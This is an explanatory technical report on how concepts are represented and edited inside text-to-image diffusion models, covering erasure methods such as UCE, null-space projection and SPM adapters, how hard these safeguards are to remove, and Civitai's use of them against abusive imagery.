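# Editing concepts inside image generators: control, misuse and auditing

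## What is a concept representation, and which safeguards depend on it?

A text-to-image generator is a system of neural networks that produces a picture from a written description, the prompt. While making an image, it computes many millions of intermediate numbers, called activations. Some patterns in these numbers, called concept representations, correspond to things a person could name, such as watercolour, a dog, a smile or nudity. Researchers can change these patterns without changing the prompt, by altering either the activations or the weights, which are the fixed numbers set by training. Such a change is called a concept edit. Artists can use concept edits to strengthen the brushwork in a picture. Developers use them to stop a model from producing pornography or copying a painter's style, which is called concept erasure. The same access might let someone restore a forbidden concept,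 or let an inspector find it without generating the picture. Both possibilities depend first on where the concept is represented and who can access that part of the system.

### From prompt to picture

The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent image generator from Alibaba's Qwen team. When a user enters the prompt "a red fox in the snow, watercolour", a separate language model first rewrites it, adding details of lighting, layout and texture that the user left out. The text encoder then splits the rewritten prompt into tokens (words or fragments of words) and computes for each token a vector, a long list of numbers that also reflects the surrounding words. The encoder is Qwen3-VL, an existing model for text and images, which the team left unchanged while it trained the denoiser.

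The image begins as random noise. To save computation, the system works on a compressed grid instead of pixels. Qwen-Image-2.0 shrinks each side of the image sixteenfold, so an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each holding 64 numbers. The denoiser uses the noisy grid and the token vectors to compute a correction that makes the grid slightly less noisy and slightly more like a fox in watercolour. It repeats this step many times, and then a decoder expands the clean grid into pixels.

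Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, give the training rule in one line. Mix a real image x₀, in compressed form, with random noise ε:

z_t = (1 − t) x₀ + t ε

Here t runs from 0 (the clean image) to 1 (pure noise). Along this straight line the rate of change is ε − x₀, and the denoiser learns to estimate it from z_t, t and the caption. Generation runs backwards from t = 1, repeatedly subtracting a small multiple of the estimate until t = 0. This method is called rectified flow. *ConceptAttention* (2025), an interpretability paper on FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, calls such models diffusion models for convenience, and this report does the same. If generation followed a perfectly straight path, one step would be enough. The Qwen team's full model takes 40 steps. The team also trained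 a second version to imitate the first in 4 steps, and judges its pictures comparable.

*Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (Liu, 2025) reports that the early denoising steps in older Stable Diffusion models settle the layout of the image. An edit applied in later steps can therefore change how a fox is painted more easily than it can change the fox itself.

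The prompt reaches the denoiser through attention layers. For each patch of the grid, an attention layer computes a weight for every token, then adds the tokens' content to the patch in proportion to those weights. "Fox" might get a large weight in a patch where an ear is forming, while "watercolour" matters in every patch.

Earlier denoisers were mostly U-Nets, convolutional networks that process the grid at several scales. In a U-Net, text enters through dedicated cross-attention layers, while other layers handle spatial arrangement and detail, so an engineer who wants to change what "watercolour" does knows which layers to edit. FLUX (from Black Forest Labs), Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, and Qwen-Image have replaced the U-Net with a diffusion transformer, which puts tokens and patches into one sequence and runs attention over all of it. *What Concepts Lie Within?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues,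 2026) reports that FLUX uses 512 text tokens and 1,024 patches for a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, which gives each attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer) an attention map of 1,536 by 1,536 weights. Stable Diffusion 3 keeps separate weights for words and patches and combines the two only in attention, but its word vectors still change in response to the emerging picture, whereas a U-Net receives them as a fixed input.

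Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor results of U-Net editing methods on transformers to this mixing. They are presenting a rival method built for transformers, so their explanation calls for some caution, but the structural point is hard to dispute because the separate layer that the older methods edited no longer exists. It may still be possible to locate concepts, because the block of the attention map in which patches attend to words serves the same function as the old cross-attention, and individual heads differ in how sensitive they are to particular concepts. Damping a small set of the most sensitive heads was enough to change the image.

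All this holds for models whose makers publish the design. OpenAI declined to say whether its Images 2.0 uses diffusion, piece-by-piece prediction or a hybrid, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* (2026). Claims about concept representations in open models therefore may not apply to it.

### Directions and subspaces

Let h be the vector of activations at one layer for one patch. Moving h along a concept direction, v, changes how strongly one concept shows in the picture and, ideally, nothing else. Steering replaces h with h + αv during generation. The size of α sets the strength of the change, and its sign determines whether the concept grows or shrinks. One direction suits a concept that varies by degree, such as a smile. Painting style varies in more than degree, so it needs several directions, which together span a concept subspace. Any vector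 h splits into a part inside the subspace, Ph, and a part outside it, (I − P)h, where P is the projection onto the subspace and I leaves a vector unchanged. One can read the concept from Ph and edit it by replacing Ph while keeping (I − P)h.

A trained network is not guaranteed to have such directions. The hope that it does comes from word embeddings, where each word has a single vector and king minus queen is close to man minus woman, as though one direction stood for sex. *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2023) formalizes this idea for image generators and states the conditions under which it is true.

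This method represents a prompt x by its score, ∇ log p(y | x), rather than by a hidden layer. For every possible image y, the score gives the small change that would most increase the probability of y under that prompt. A diffusion model's denoiser already computes the score, up to a factor that depends on the noise level, so the method needs no extra training.

The argument itself is short. Assume that an image divides into a part that depends only on style, a part that depends only on content, and a remainder that depends on neither. The probability of the image is then a style factor times a content factor times a leftover. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients:

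score = style term + content term + remainder

Change the style, and only the style term moves. The differences that this term can produce span the style subspace, and the edit follows directly:

s_edit = (I − P) s[original prompt] + P s[new prompt]

Wang and colleagues estimate P by writing prompts that differ only in the concept and subtracting their scores. For a concept with L possible values, the subspace has at most L − 1 dimensions, so one direction is enough for dog-versus-cat. Style has many more values, but if it breaks down into independent attributes such as colour, stroke and texture, the bounds for each attribute add instead of multiplying. Five attributes with four values each would give 1,024 styles but a subspace of at most 15 dimensions. This is why Wang and colleagues could map the style subspace in their experiments with a list of 28 style names.

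A demonstration of concept algebra paired seven styles with seven subjects that rarely occur together in training data, such as a nuclear power plant as a Baroque painting. Stable Diffusion produced each of the 49 combinations in three ways: by asking for it in the prompt, by adding the score of the style without any projection, and by concept algebra. Ten raters compared the results with reference pictures for style and content. They favoured concept algebra in 47.6% of cases, plain addition in 16.4% and prompting in 16.2%, and judged all three bad in 19.8%. The projection clearly made a difference, though in more than half the cases the raters preferred another picture or none. Timing also helped the edit, because the first fifth of the denoising steps used only the original prompt to preserve the content. This fits Liu's observation about layout.

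The assumption that the image divides in this way is called causal separability, and the paper includes a case where it fails. Male deer usually have antlers and male humans do not, so no part of an image carries sex independently of species. When Wang and colleagues derived a sex direction from a buck and a doe and applied it to a portrait of a nurse, it failed to produce a male nurse. For a diffusion model, separability must hold at every noise level, and the theory also assumes that the model has learned the true distribution of images. The appearance of nudity or violence depends heavily on the setting, so these concepts may not be separable in the way that dog-versus-cat is.

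This theory also differs from most practical editing. The subspace in Concept Algebra belongs to a particular noisy image, and the method recomputes it at every step, which takes a lot of computation. An editor would much rather have one direction in a hidden layer that works for all images, or a ready-made inventory of such directions, which sparse autoencoders (small networks that rewrite activations as a few active features) are meant to supply. Wang and colleagues leave open how their subspaces relate to hidden layers, and their result makes such directions plausible without proving that they exist.

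### Where the safeguards sit

Developers can intervene at five main points to keep an image generator from producing prohibited pictures. Only two of the resulting safeguards act directly on concept representations, and this pair differs from the two built into the model's weights.

| Safeguard | Where it sits | Acts on concept representations | Detachable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Before training | Indirectly, by removing examples | No |
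| Concept erasure | In the weights | Yes | No |
| Inference-time steering | In the code that runs the denoiser | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt filter | Before the text encoder | No | Yes |
| Image filter | After the decoder | No | Yes |

One safeguard is to filter unsafe images out of the training data. *MONET* (2026), an open collection of captioned images, dropped 1.29 million images that an earlier safety revision of its web source had flagged, then another 1.19 million that at least one of three classifiers flagged, leaving 118.6 million. A hand check of the 100 images most similar to a small set of known unsafe ones found nothing further. *MONET* acknowledges that no filtering can guarantee full coverage, and such a small check is weak evidence about rare unsafe images in so large a pool. Esser and colleagues filtered sexual content from the training data of Stable Diffusion 3 in a similar way,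 and the Qwen team lists a filter for such content among the eight it applies first. Filtering is also limited because generators can combine concepts, as the Baroque power plant shows. Even if every picture of a combination is removed, a generator may still produce it from concepts it learned separately.

*Disciplined Diffusion* (2026), a paper on suppressing sexual images, groups Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose developers retrained it on filtered data, with external filters that leave the denoising process alone. This grouping doesn't help show who can remove a safeguard, because a training set, unlike an external filter, can't be detached from a finished model.

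*Concept erasure* changes a model that already has the concept. *Disciplined Diffusion* cites Erased Stable Diffusion, a method that fine-tunes the weights (trains them a little further) until an explicit concept no longer appears. Commercial developers do something comparable. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-dev* is an open-weight model, which anyone who accepts the licence can download and run. Its model card describes several rounds of fine-tuning to suppress concepts that could be used to make child sexual abuse material (CSAM) or intimate images of people without their consent. The company's *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) reports that this work removed 77 to 98% of the vulnerabilities found in earlier versions of its models. Black Forest Labs commissioned an outside firm, Cinder, to do the testing, which used nearly 4,000 prompts.

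*Inference-time steering* leaves the model's weights unchanged. As the image forms, the method of Zhang and colleagues measures how strongly each word of the prompt engages each attention head. It compares these profiles with stored profiles of risky and harmless words, then reduces attention to words that resemble the risky ones. The safeguard is extra code around the denoiser, so it protects only while that code runs. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume an attacker who can send prompts and see the images but cannot touch the weights, the defence or the machine.

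*Prompt filters and image filters* are separate classifiers with their own representations, so they don't depend on the generator having concept directions. According to OpenAI's September 2026 system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, the system refuses some requests before they reach the image generator. A separate safety model then checks all text and images that go into the generator, and checks the finished picture before the user sees it. Black Forest Labs also ships prompt and image filters with FLUX.2-dev, but relies on the licence to require deployers to use them or review outputs by hand. The company says it may contact known deployers at random to verify compliance. These checks can't cover deployers it doesn't know about, and the company acknowledges that people can run open-weight models without appropriate safeguards.

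### Who can reach the representation

An ordinary user of a hosted service can edit the prompt, often supply reference pictures, and inspect the images the service lets through. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker with this access in their threat model. Every safeguard in the table stays in place for such a user, who can affect the concept representation only through prompts and reference pictures.

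An operator can also give users a concept slider, a control that moves the model along one direction. The user picks a strength and perhaps a sign. The underlying vector stays hidden, but a user who makes the same picture at several settings learns a good deal about what the direction does and what else it changes. The operator controls how much freedom this gives by deciding which concepts get a slider, how far it moves and whether an image filter still checks the result. A prompt filter alone has less information about the requested image, because an edit can carry information that the text does not contain. In a harmless example, Wang and colleagues replaced the sex component of a nurse's portrait with the average of "a male nurse" and "a female nurse". This produced androgynous figures from a setting that need not correspond to any English prompt.

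White-box access means being able to read and change a model's weights and activations. A company's engineers have it for their closed models, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model has it too. Hardware is no longer much of an obstacle. Black Forest Labs released FLUX 3 Image Klein, which has 5.6 billion parameters, on 15 October 2026, and Clubic's *Pas besoin d’un PC de luxe... Cette IA génère des images bluffantes* reports that a compressed version runs on some consumer graphics cards with 8 gigabytes of memory. Someone with white-box access can turn off any detachable safeguard and can also change the weights that contain any built-in ones. The same access lets a researcher record activations and train a probe, a simple classifier, to detect a concept in them without relying on the finished image.

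The usual vehicle for sharing a change to the weights is a LoRA adapter, short for low-rank adapter. Fine-tuning a whole model produces a complete new set of weights. An adapter leaves each original weight matrix W as it is and adds a correction, the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has only 16 columns and A only 16 rows, the correction needs 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. Training adjusts only B and A, and the result is a small file that other people can load on top of the same base model to get a style, a character or a type of image. Whatever the input, the correction can change the layer's output only within a 16-dimensional space. This space resembles a concept subspace, but training on example pictures does nothing to confine it to one concept. Some developers encourage LoRA training.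 The model card of Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein] 4B Base*, for example, recommends the model for it.

Platforms such as Hugging Face and CivitAI host models and adapters that other people upload. In principle they have white-box access to every file they store, so they can read the weights and run the model, and they can restrict downloads or delete the file. But there are many files to check. At one count, the Hugging Face page for FLUX.2-dev alone listed 65 adapters and 26 fine-tuned versions. To learn what an adapter does, a platform also has to test it together with its base model. Once a user has downloaded the files, the platform cannot see the prompts or the images, and deleting the original does not remove the copies.

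Black Forest Labs still relies on Hugging Face and CivitAI to moderate adapters made for abuse. The company says its evaluation could not directly measure how well the erasure in FLUX.2 withstands fine-tuning or LoRA adapters, though it expects tampering to be harder than with other models.

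## How is a concept edited in practice?

An engineer can edit a concept by using a LoRA adapter, by changing the model's activations while it generates an image, or by making a one-time change to some of its weights. All three methods are based on projection onto a concept subspace.

### Subtracting a direction

When the subspace is a single direction, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. Let w be a concept direction of length 1 and h the activations for one patch at one layer. The dot product w·h is the concept's score: it measures how far h extends along w. To remove the concept, subtract exactly that much of w:

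h′ = h − (w·h)w

This is steering in which the strength α is set separately for each patch. It equals minus the patch's score, so a patch with a score of zero doesn't change. One simple way to find the direction w is to average the activations over prompts that contain the concept, subtract the average over matching prompts that lack it, and scale the result to length 1. A sparse autoencoder can also supply a direction.

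If w = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (2, 1, 3), the score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The edit subtracts 2w = (1.2, 1.6, 0), which leaves h′ = (0.8, −0.6, 3). The new score is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. The third entry is still 3 because w is 0 there. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of entries, but the steps are the same.

Suppose that a harmless concept lies along u = (1, 0, 0). The edit unintentionally lowers its score from 2 to 0.8. The loss is (w·h)(w·u) = 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, the score of the unwanted concept times the overlap between the two directions. If the two directions were at right angles, the harmless concept would lose nothing. The score of a second harmless concept, along (0, 1, 0), falls further, from 1 to −0.6. If w represented nudity, the harmless concepts affected might be skin, beaches or Renaissance painting.

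The same edit can be made to the weights instead. The vector h usually comes from multiplying an input x by a weight matrix, h = Wx, so replacing W with (I − wwᵀ)W removes the direction w from h for every image, with no extra code at generation time. This still removes any part of other concepts that lies along w, and the methods below differ mainly in how they handle that overlap.

### Unified Concept Editing

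Unified Concept Editing, or UCE, uses the vectors of words, rather than activations from inside the denoiser, to rewrite the denoiser's weights (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023, *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*). In a U-Net, each cross-attention layer has two matrices that act on a token's vector c. The first produces a key, W_k c, which determines how strongly each patch attends to the token. The second produces a value, W_v c, which is the content the patch then receives. If an artist's name produces the key and value that "art" produced before the edit, those layers give the denoiser no information that the user asked for that artist.

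UCE handles both matrices in the same way, so write W₀ for either of them before the edit and W for the same matrix afterwards. The engineer draws up a list E of concepts to change, each with a replacement c*, and a list P of concepts to preserve. The best W makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ_E ‖Wcᵢ − W₀cᵢ*‖² + Σ_P ‖Wcⱼ − W₀cⱼ‖²

The first term is the "change these" term. It is zero when every concept on the list produces exactly what its replacement used to produce. The "preserve these" term is zero when every concept on the second list still produces what it did before. This is ordinary least squares, the method that fits a line to scattered points, so calculus gives the answer directly. Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives

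Σ_E (Wcᵢ − W₀cᵢ*)cᵢᵀ + Σ_P (Wcⱼ − W₀cⱼ)cⱼᵀ = 0

Collect the terms that contain W on one side, and multiply by an inverse:

W = (Σ_E W₀cᵢ*cᵢᵀ + Σ_P W₀cⱼcⱼᵀ)(Σ_E cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ_P cⱼcⱼᵀ)⁻¹

A formula of this kind is called a closed form because it gives the result directly, whereas training approaches a result in small steps. It needs no images, and Gandikota and colleagues report that an edit takes less than a minute. The inverse exists only if the listed vectors together cover every dimension of the embedding space. *Empty SPACE* (2026), a later paper on erasure, therefore writes UCE with a third term that guarantees that the inverse exists and also helps with preservation. An earlier method, TIME, used a general penalty on any change to W for the same purpose.

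The choice of replacement determines the kind of edit. To erase a style, Gandikota and colleagues map the artist's name to "art". To moderate nudity, they map the word to an empty prompt. To correct a bias, they add small amounts of other concepts to a word's target. Women appeared for only 6% of Stable Diffusion's "CEO" prompts, so they added attributes such as "female", generated test images, adjusted the amounts and repeated until the ratio was nearly even. They then moved the profession to the preserve list so that the next correction would not change it. Over 35 professions, the average deviation from an even split fell from 0.67 to 0.22, on a scale where 0 is perfect balance. Concept algebra, the score-based method of Wang, Gui and colleagues, reached 0.43 in the same test.

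Erasing objects worked very well. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten objects one at a time, such as a French horn and a golf ball, and ran an image classifier on 500 pictures per object. The classifier recognised the requested object 78.2% of the time before the edit and 2.6% afterwards. Recognition of the other nine objects hardly changed, at 78.2% before and 79.8% after, even without a preserve list. Erasing nudity worked less well. On 4,703 prompts from a public test set of risky requests, a detector flagged 49% fewer images after the word "nudity" was erased. UCE edits only what the listed words produce, and a risky prompt need not contain "nudity" or anything close to it. Whether the edit withstands someone trying to undo it is a separate question.

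The method also doesn't scale indefinitely. Gandikota and colleagues erased growing numbers of artists and then generated images for ordinary captions. They measured how well each image matched its caption (CLIP score, higher is better) and how far the images as a group differed from real photographs (FID, lower is better).

| Artists erased | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.32 | 14.49 |
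| 50 | 31.22 | 15.10 |
| 100 | 30.08 | 15.09 |
| 500 | 21.06 | 72.40 |
| 1,000 | 16.79 | 85.48 |

The model breaks down somewhere between 100 and 500 erased artists, even though the preserve list held all the remaining artists out of 1,000. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that a model needs a critical mass of artists to draw well. Another likely cause is overlap, which builds up as more artists are erased.

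Suppose the embedding space has two dimensions, and we want to erase c = (0.6, 0.8) while preserving (1, 0) and (0, 1). Let d = W₀c* − W₀c be the full shift that the erasure calls for. With a single concept to erase, the solution simplifies to W − W₀ = d cᵀN⁻¹, where N is the matrix that the formula inverts. In this example, N⁻¹c = c/2. The output for the erased concept therefore shifts by only 0.5d, while the outputs for the preserved concepts shift by 0.3d and 0.4d. Least squares spreads the error over the concepts on both lists, so none of them gets exactly its target output.

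*Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, CVPR 2026) proves the general version. If, after rescaling by N, a preserved concept overlaps with the erased one by a factor λ, its output changes by at least λ times the change in the erased concept's output. In the example, λ is 0.6 for one neighbour and 0.8 for the other, the same overlaps as in the projection above.

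### Protecting the neighbours

An engineer who refuses the compromise can turn preservation from a preference into a constraint. Instead of asking for small changes to the protected concepts, require that there be none:

(W − W₀)cⱼ = 0 for every protected cⱼ

The edit may then respond only to directions in which no protected concept has any component. These directions form what linear algebra calls a null space. For a single erased concept the solution is again short. Let q be the part of c at right angles to all the protected concepts. Then

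W − W₀ = d qᵀ / ‖q‖²

In the earlier example with c = (0.6, 0.8), protecting only (1, 0) gives q = (0, 0.8), and the edit shifts any input by 1.25d times its second entry. The erased concept shifts by 0.8 × 1.25d = d, which is complete erasure, and the protected concept does not move. But (0, 1), which is no longer on the list, shifts by 1.25d, compared with 0.8d under a plain edit that also erased c completely. Protecting the listed neighbour therefore increases the damage to the unlisted one. If both neighbours were on the list, q would be zero and no edit could erase c.

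*ACE* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to long lists of concepts. It first finds the change that would erase the unwanted concepts, then projects that change onto the null space of a collection of normal prompts. A third step deals with cross-attention, where erased and normal words interact again because the image patches attend to both. This step makes the replacement keys orthogonal to the values of normal words, and the replacement values orthogonal to those words' keys.

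ACE improves on UCE most where UCE breaks down, as it does when many concepts are erased. After erasing 1,000 concepts from Stable Diffusion, Wang, Fang and colleagues measured a CLIP score of 29.20 with ACE and 22.10 with UCE, against 31.43 for the original model. FID, where lower is better, was 47.36 with ACE and 69.17 with UCE. In the nudity test, both methods cut the share of images with nudity from 14% to 2%. Across all their experiments, they report average improvements of 24.56% in the match between image and prompt and 34.82% in image quality, at about 1% of the computing time of the methods they compared. Their figures do not support their claim that the images after 1,000 erasures are indistinguishable from the original model's, because the original's FID was 14.37, less than a third of ACE's.

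The method of Zhang, Cheng and colleagues uses two projections. The first builds the replacement from several harmless concepts by keeping the part of the erased concept that lies in the space they span, whereas UCE needs a hand-picked word such as "art". This keeps the replacement as close to the original as the harmless concepts allow, which generally makes the edit smaller. The second projection is the null-space constraint. When the protected list is long and q gets close to zero, the method can protect only the list's main directions, and a theorem bounds how far the protected concepts can then drift.

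On Stable Diffusion 1.4, with the same ten objects that Gandikota and colleagues used, the classifier still recognised the erased object in 0.8% of images after double projection and in 7.8% after UCE. Recognition of the other nine objects dropped by 2.4 percentage points after double projection and by 6.7 after UCE. Nearly all of the gap in erasure comes from golf balls and cassette players, which were still recognisable in 56% and 12% of images after UCE. Without these two, the averages are 0.75% for double projection and 1.25% for UCE. Gandikota and colleagues had found golf balls in only 0.8% of their own images after UCE, so the result must depend a good deal on the settings and the counting method. Double projection's advantage in preservation is more even across objects, though erasing church, tench or golf ball still lowered recognition of the other objects by about five or six points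 each.

The constraint guarantees no change, so there should have been no drop. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues trace the discrepancy to the text encoder. The constraint protects the embedding of a word such as "parachute", but the encoder adds a vector for the word's position in the prompt and mixes in information from the surrounding words. The vector that reaches the edited layer is therefore close to the protected one but not equal to it. By the same reasoning, a mathematical guarantee about a list of words covers only part of the effect of those words in real prompts.

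FLUX gave a cleaner result. It has no separate cross-attention layers, so Zhang, Cheng and colleagues edited the embedding layers of its text encoders, where a word's position does not yet matter. Recognition of the erased objects fell from 90.6% to 1.0% with double projection and to 23.9% with UCE, while recognition of other objects dropped by 0.6 and 2.2 points, respectively. Closed-form editing can therefore still work on a diffusion transformer if engineers apply it earlier in the model. But an edit there changes how the model encodes a word and leaves the denoiser still able to draw the object.

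On one consumer graphics card, UCE took 7.2 seconds and double projection took 7.4, so speed is not a reason to prefer UCE over double projection. Three methods that rely on training or pruning took between 6 and 91 minutes.

Other variants change where the edit is made or what data it is computed from. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) describes LocoEdit, which restricts the update to the layers and heads most responsible for the concept, and MACE, which trains an adapter for each concept and then fuses up to 100 of them with a closed-form step. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026) describes CASE, which again uses activations. It computes the weight edit from cross-attention outputs recorded during denoising, using short phrases that name the concept and others that name things to keep. The argument for using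 activations is that they reflect what the denoiser does with a request, while a text vector describes only the request itself.

### An adapter with one dimension

The concept semi-permeable membrane, or SPM, leaves the original weights alone. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, add to each chosen layer the thinnest possible adapter. Where the layer computed y = Wx, it now computes

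y = Wx + (r·x)s

The dot product of r with the input measures how strongly the input is associated with the concept, and the layer adds the correction s in proportion. This is a rank-1 LoRA adapter, in which the two thin matrices are a single row and a single column. It also generalizes projection, since setting r = Wᵀw and s = −w gives exactly h − (w·h)w. Training can improve on projection because it can set r and s independently.

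The training objective has two parts. The first trains the adapter until the denoiser responds to a target concept, such as Snoopy, as it would to a substitute, or moves its response slightly further from the target. The second samples points from across the text encoder's space, favouring those far from the target, and penalises any change in the denoiser's response to them. Lyu and colleagues call this second part latent anchoring. It serves the same purpose as a preserve list without requiring anyone to write one.

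A third mechanism multiplies each SPM's correction by a factor during generation. The factor is either the similarity between the prompt and the concept's name or the share of the name's tokens that occur in the prompt, whichever is larger. The token share covers prompts that the similarity score underrates. For example, a long prompt about a night sky "in the style of Van Gogh" had a similarity of only 0.46 to "Van Gogh", but it contained the whole name, so the SPM ran at full strength. A prompt that asks for Picasso barely activates the Van Gogh SPM.

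Lyu and colleagues compared SPM with Erased Stable Diffusion, the fine-tuning method, by erasing Snoopy. An automatic classifier, choosing between Snoopy and the substitute, labelled 78% of the pictures from Erased Stable Diffusion as the substitute but only 20% of those from SPM, so SPM's erasure was clearly weaker. However, SPM disturbed related concepts far less. Pictures of Mickey Mouse differed from the original model's by an FID of 28 with SPM and 129 with Erased Stable Diffusion, and SPM left general image quality unchanged. The choice between the methods therefore depends on whether removing the concept or preserving the model's other output matters more.

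The result for nudity was stronger. With an SPM trained only on the word "nudity", a detector counted 85.3% fewer exposed body parts on the same 4,703 risky prompts that Gandikota and colleagues used. The reduction was less than 30% for Stable Diffusion 2, whose developers had filtered the training data. UCE's 49% figure is not directly comparable because it counts images, not body parts, and comes from a different test run.

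An SPM also transfers between related models. Lyu and colleagues trained theirs on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and applied them without further training to version 1.5 and to popular community models derived from it. A platform that hosts thousands of derivatives would therefore not need to train an SPM separately for each one. Training one SPM took about 1.2 hours on a data-centre graphics card. Each SPM in use added 0.15 seconds to the 3 seconds needed to generate an image, so using 20 would double the waiting time.

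### Civitai's own generator

Civitai hosts models and runs an image generator on its site. In April 2024 it announced that it had developed SPM technology, building on existing research, to disable a model's ability to generate harmful content, including CSAM, without reducing the quality of other images. Civitai's public code adapts the code by Lyu and colleagues and has settings for three families of models. The company trained a separate SPM for each concept, merged them into one, tested the merged SPM on the situations that each had covered alone, and adjusted the merge.

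Merging is simple addition. For several SPMs, each with its own r and s, the layer's matrix becomes

W + s₁r₁ᵀ + s₂r₂ᵀ + …

A merged file of this kind need not slow generation down. But according to the instructions with the code, an SPM loaded like an ordinary LoRA adapter no longer depends on the prompt and affects other concepts more. The same would be true of a merged set unless the generator controls each SPM's strength separately.

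Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, collected reports from Civitai and other companies that had signed its safety commitments. Civitai reported no new progress in October 2024, and reporting has since become annual for companies that choose to take part (Thorn, 2025). *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2025) records that by January 2025 Civitai had SPMs working in the models it ran on its own servers. Civitai also restricted certain models to use on its site, where it could apply filters and SPMs.

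This protection doesn't cover images made on a user's own computer. Portnoff states that, to meet its commitment, Civitai would have to build the same mitigations into the models people download from it. The company was trying to do this for one older family of open models. It had succeeded with a single series and was testing the rest. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), which covers the year to April 2025, lists the same work as unfinished.

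According to that report, since joining the commitments Civitai had flagged 338,292 prompts as attempts to generate sexual exploitation material involving children, and had confirmed 191 generated images as AI-made CSAM. It had also removed 282 hosted models that could produce such material, and had restored 15 of them with mitigations. Three months earlier it had removed 198 and restored 15, so in that quarter it removed 84 more and restored none. All these figures come from Civitai, and Thorn did not verify them.

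These figures reflect prompt filters, image classifiers, human reviewers and user reports working together, so they don't measure what the SPMs achieved. Testing the SPMs would require running the same prompts with and without them. The 191 confirmed images show that the site's combined defences did not stop everything before generation. The true number may be higher, because Civitai put the accuracy of its image classifiers at only 75 to 80%.

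It is unclear whether Civitai still uses SPMs. In *From Regex to Real-Time* (November 2025), the company describes them in the past tense, as part of a set-up that "mostly" worked at the start of 2025. Its list of what was running by November includes text scanning, image classification, celebrity detection, CSAM detection with Thorn and user ratings, but not SPMs. Civitai does not say in the article that it dropped them. The most recent evidence of their use is the report for the year to April 2025.

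According to the same article, SPMs could prevent certain *combinations* of content. This is harder than erasing one concept because a single r·x is linear. If the vector for a combination is roughly the sum of its ingredients' vectors, an r that responds to the combination must also respond to at least one ingredient alone. The merged adapter would then tend to weaken some permitted images along with the forbidden ones.

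### Cost, permanence and access

| Route | Cost | How long it lasts | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | A small calculation in each edited layer, at every step of every image | As long as the added code runs | Whoever runs the model |
| Weights, closed form | Seconds to a minute for each edit, nothing extra per image | In every copy of the edited file, until someone changes the weights again | Anyone who holds the weights |
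| Adapter (SPM) | About 1.2 hours of training per concept, then 0.15 seconds per image | As long as it stays loaded, or as long as the file if merged | Anyone with the weights can train one, and anyone running a related model can load it |

All three routes need white-box access. The difference in permanence matters most for an open-weight model, because the developer has to edit the weights for the change to be included in the file people download. Even then, people can use an older, unedited copy if one is still available.

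If a weight edit damages a neighbouring concept, it affects everyone who uses that file, and the developer can correct it only by issuing a new version. An operator can unload a faulty adapter at once. Activation edits are the most adjustable, since their strength can change from one prompt or denoising step to the next. An SPM keeps some of this flexibility because its strength depends on the prompt, as long as it isn't merged into the weights.

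For a company, the staff time behind each change can matter more than the computing time. *From Regex to Real-Time* reports that under Civitai's old system, which included SPMs, every new edge case meant engineering work, a review and days of delay. In April 2025 payment processors required Civitai to add several new content categories. The company did this in hours by editing the written policy behind an image classifier, and it says the same change would have taken weeks with the old system.

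## How precisely can a concept be controlled?

The edits described so far mostly take their directions from words, and erasing one concept damages another when their directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns its directions from the denoiser's activations. If each SAE feature represented a single concept, an engineer could turn one down without changing the rest of the picture. In tests on image generators, SAE features locate many concepts in a picture quite accurately, but steering with them often spoils the picture.

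### From activations to features

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The input x is the activation vector for one patch at one layer, which has 1,280 entries in the part of Stable Diffusion studied by Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*. The encoder computes 20,480 feature values from it, sixteen times as many, sets the negative ones to zero and keeps only the k largest:

z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc))

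With k = 32, more than 99.8% of the entries of z are zero. The decoder then rebuilds the input:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Here b_pre and b_enc are learned offsets. Each column of W_dec is a direction of length 1. The decoder multiplies about 32 of these directions by their features' values and adds them up.

Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + α L_aux

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second makes features that have stopped activating help with the reconstruction, so that they become active again. Neither term refers to concepts such as dogs or watercolour, but an SAE with so few features available per patch is expected to reconstruct best if its features match things that recur in many pictures.

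Cywiński and Deja generated images from 81,600 simple prompts and recorded the activations of 256 patches at each of 50 denoising steps. This produced about a billion vectors for each of two layers, one that matters most for objects and the other for style. They trained a separate SAE on each layer. Both SAEs left 18 to 20% of the variation in the activations unexplained, so SAeUron adds the missing part back after every edit to keep the reconstruction error from altering the image.

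The features come without names. To match them to a concept c, Cywiński and Deja compare images that contain c with images that don't. Let μᵢ be the average value of feature i over a set of images. Then

score(i, c) = μᵢ(with c) / Σⱼ μⱼ(with c) − μᵢ(without c) / Σⱼ μⱼ(without c)

Each fraction is the feature's share of all feature activity. A feature that accounts for 4% of the activity in pictures of flowers and 0.5% elsewhere scores 0.035. A feature that is active in every picture has two similar shares, so it scores close to zero. The calculation runs separately for each denoising step, because a half-finished picture of a flower may activate different features from a finished one.

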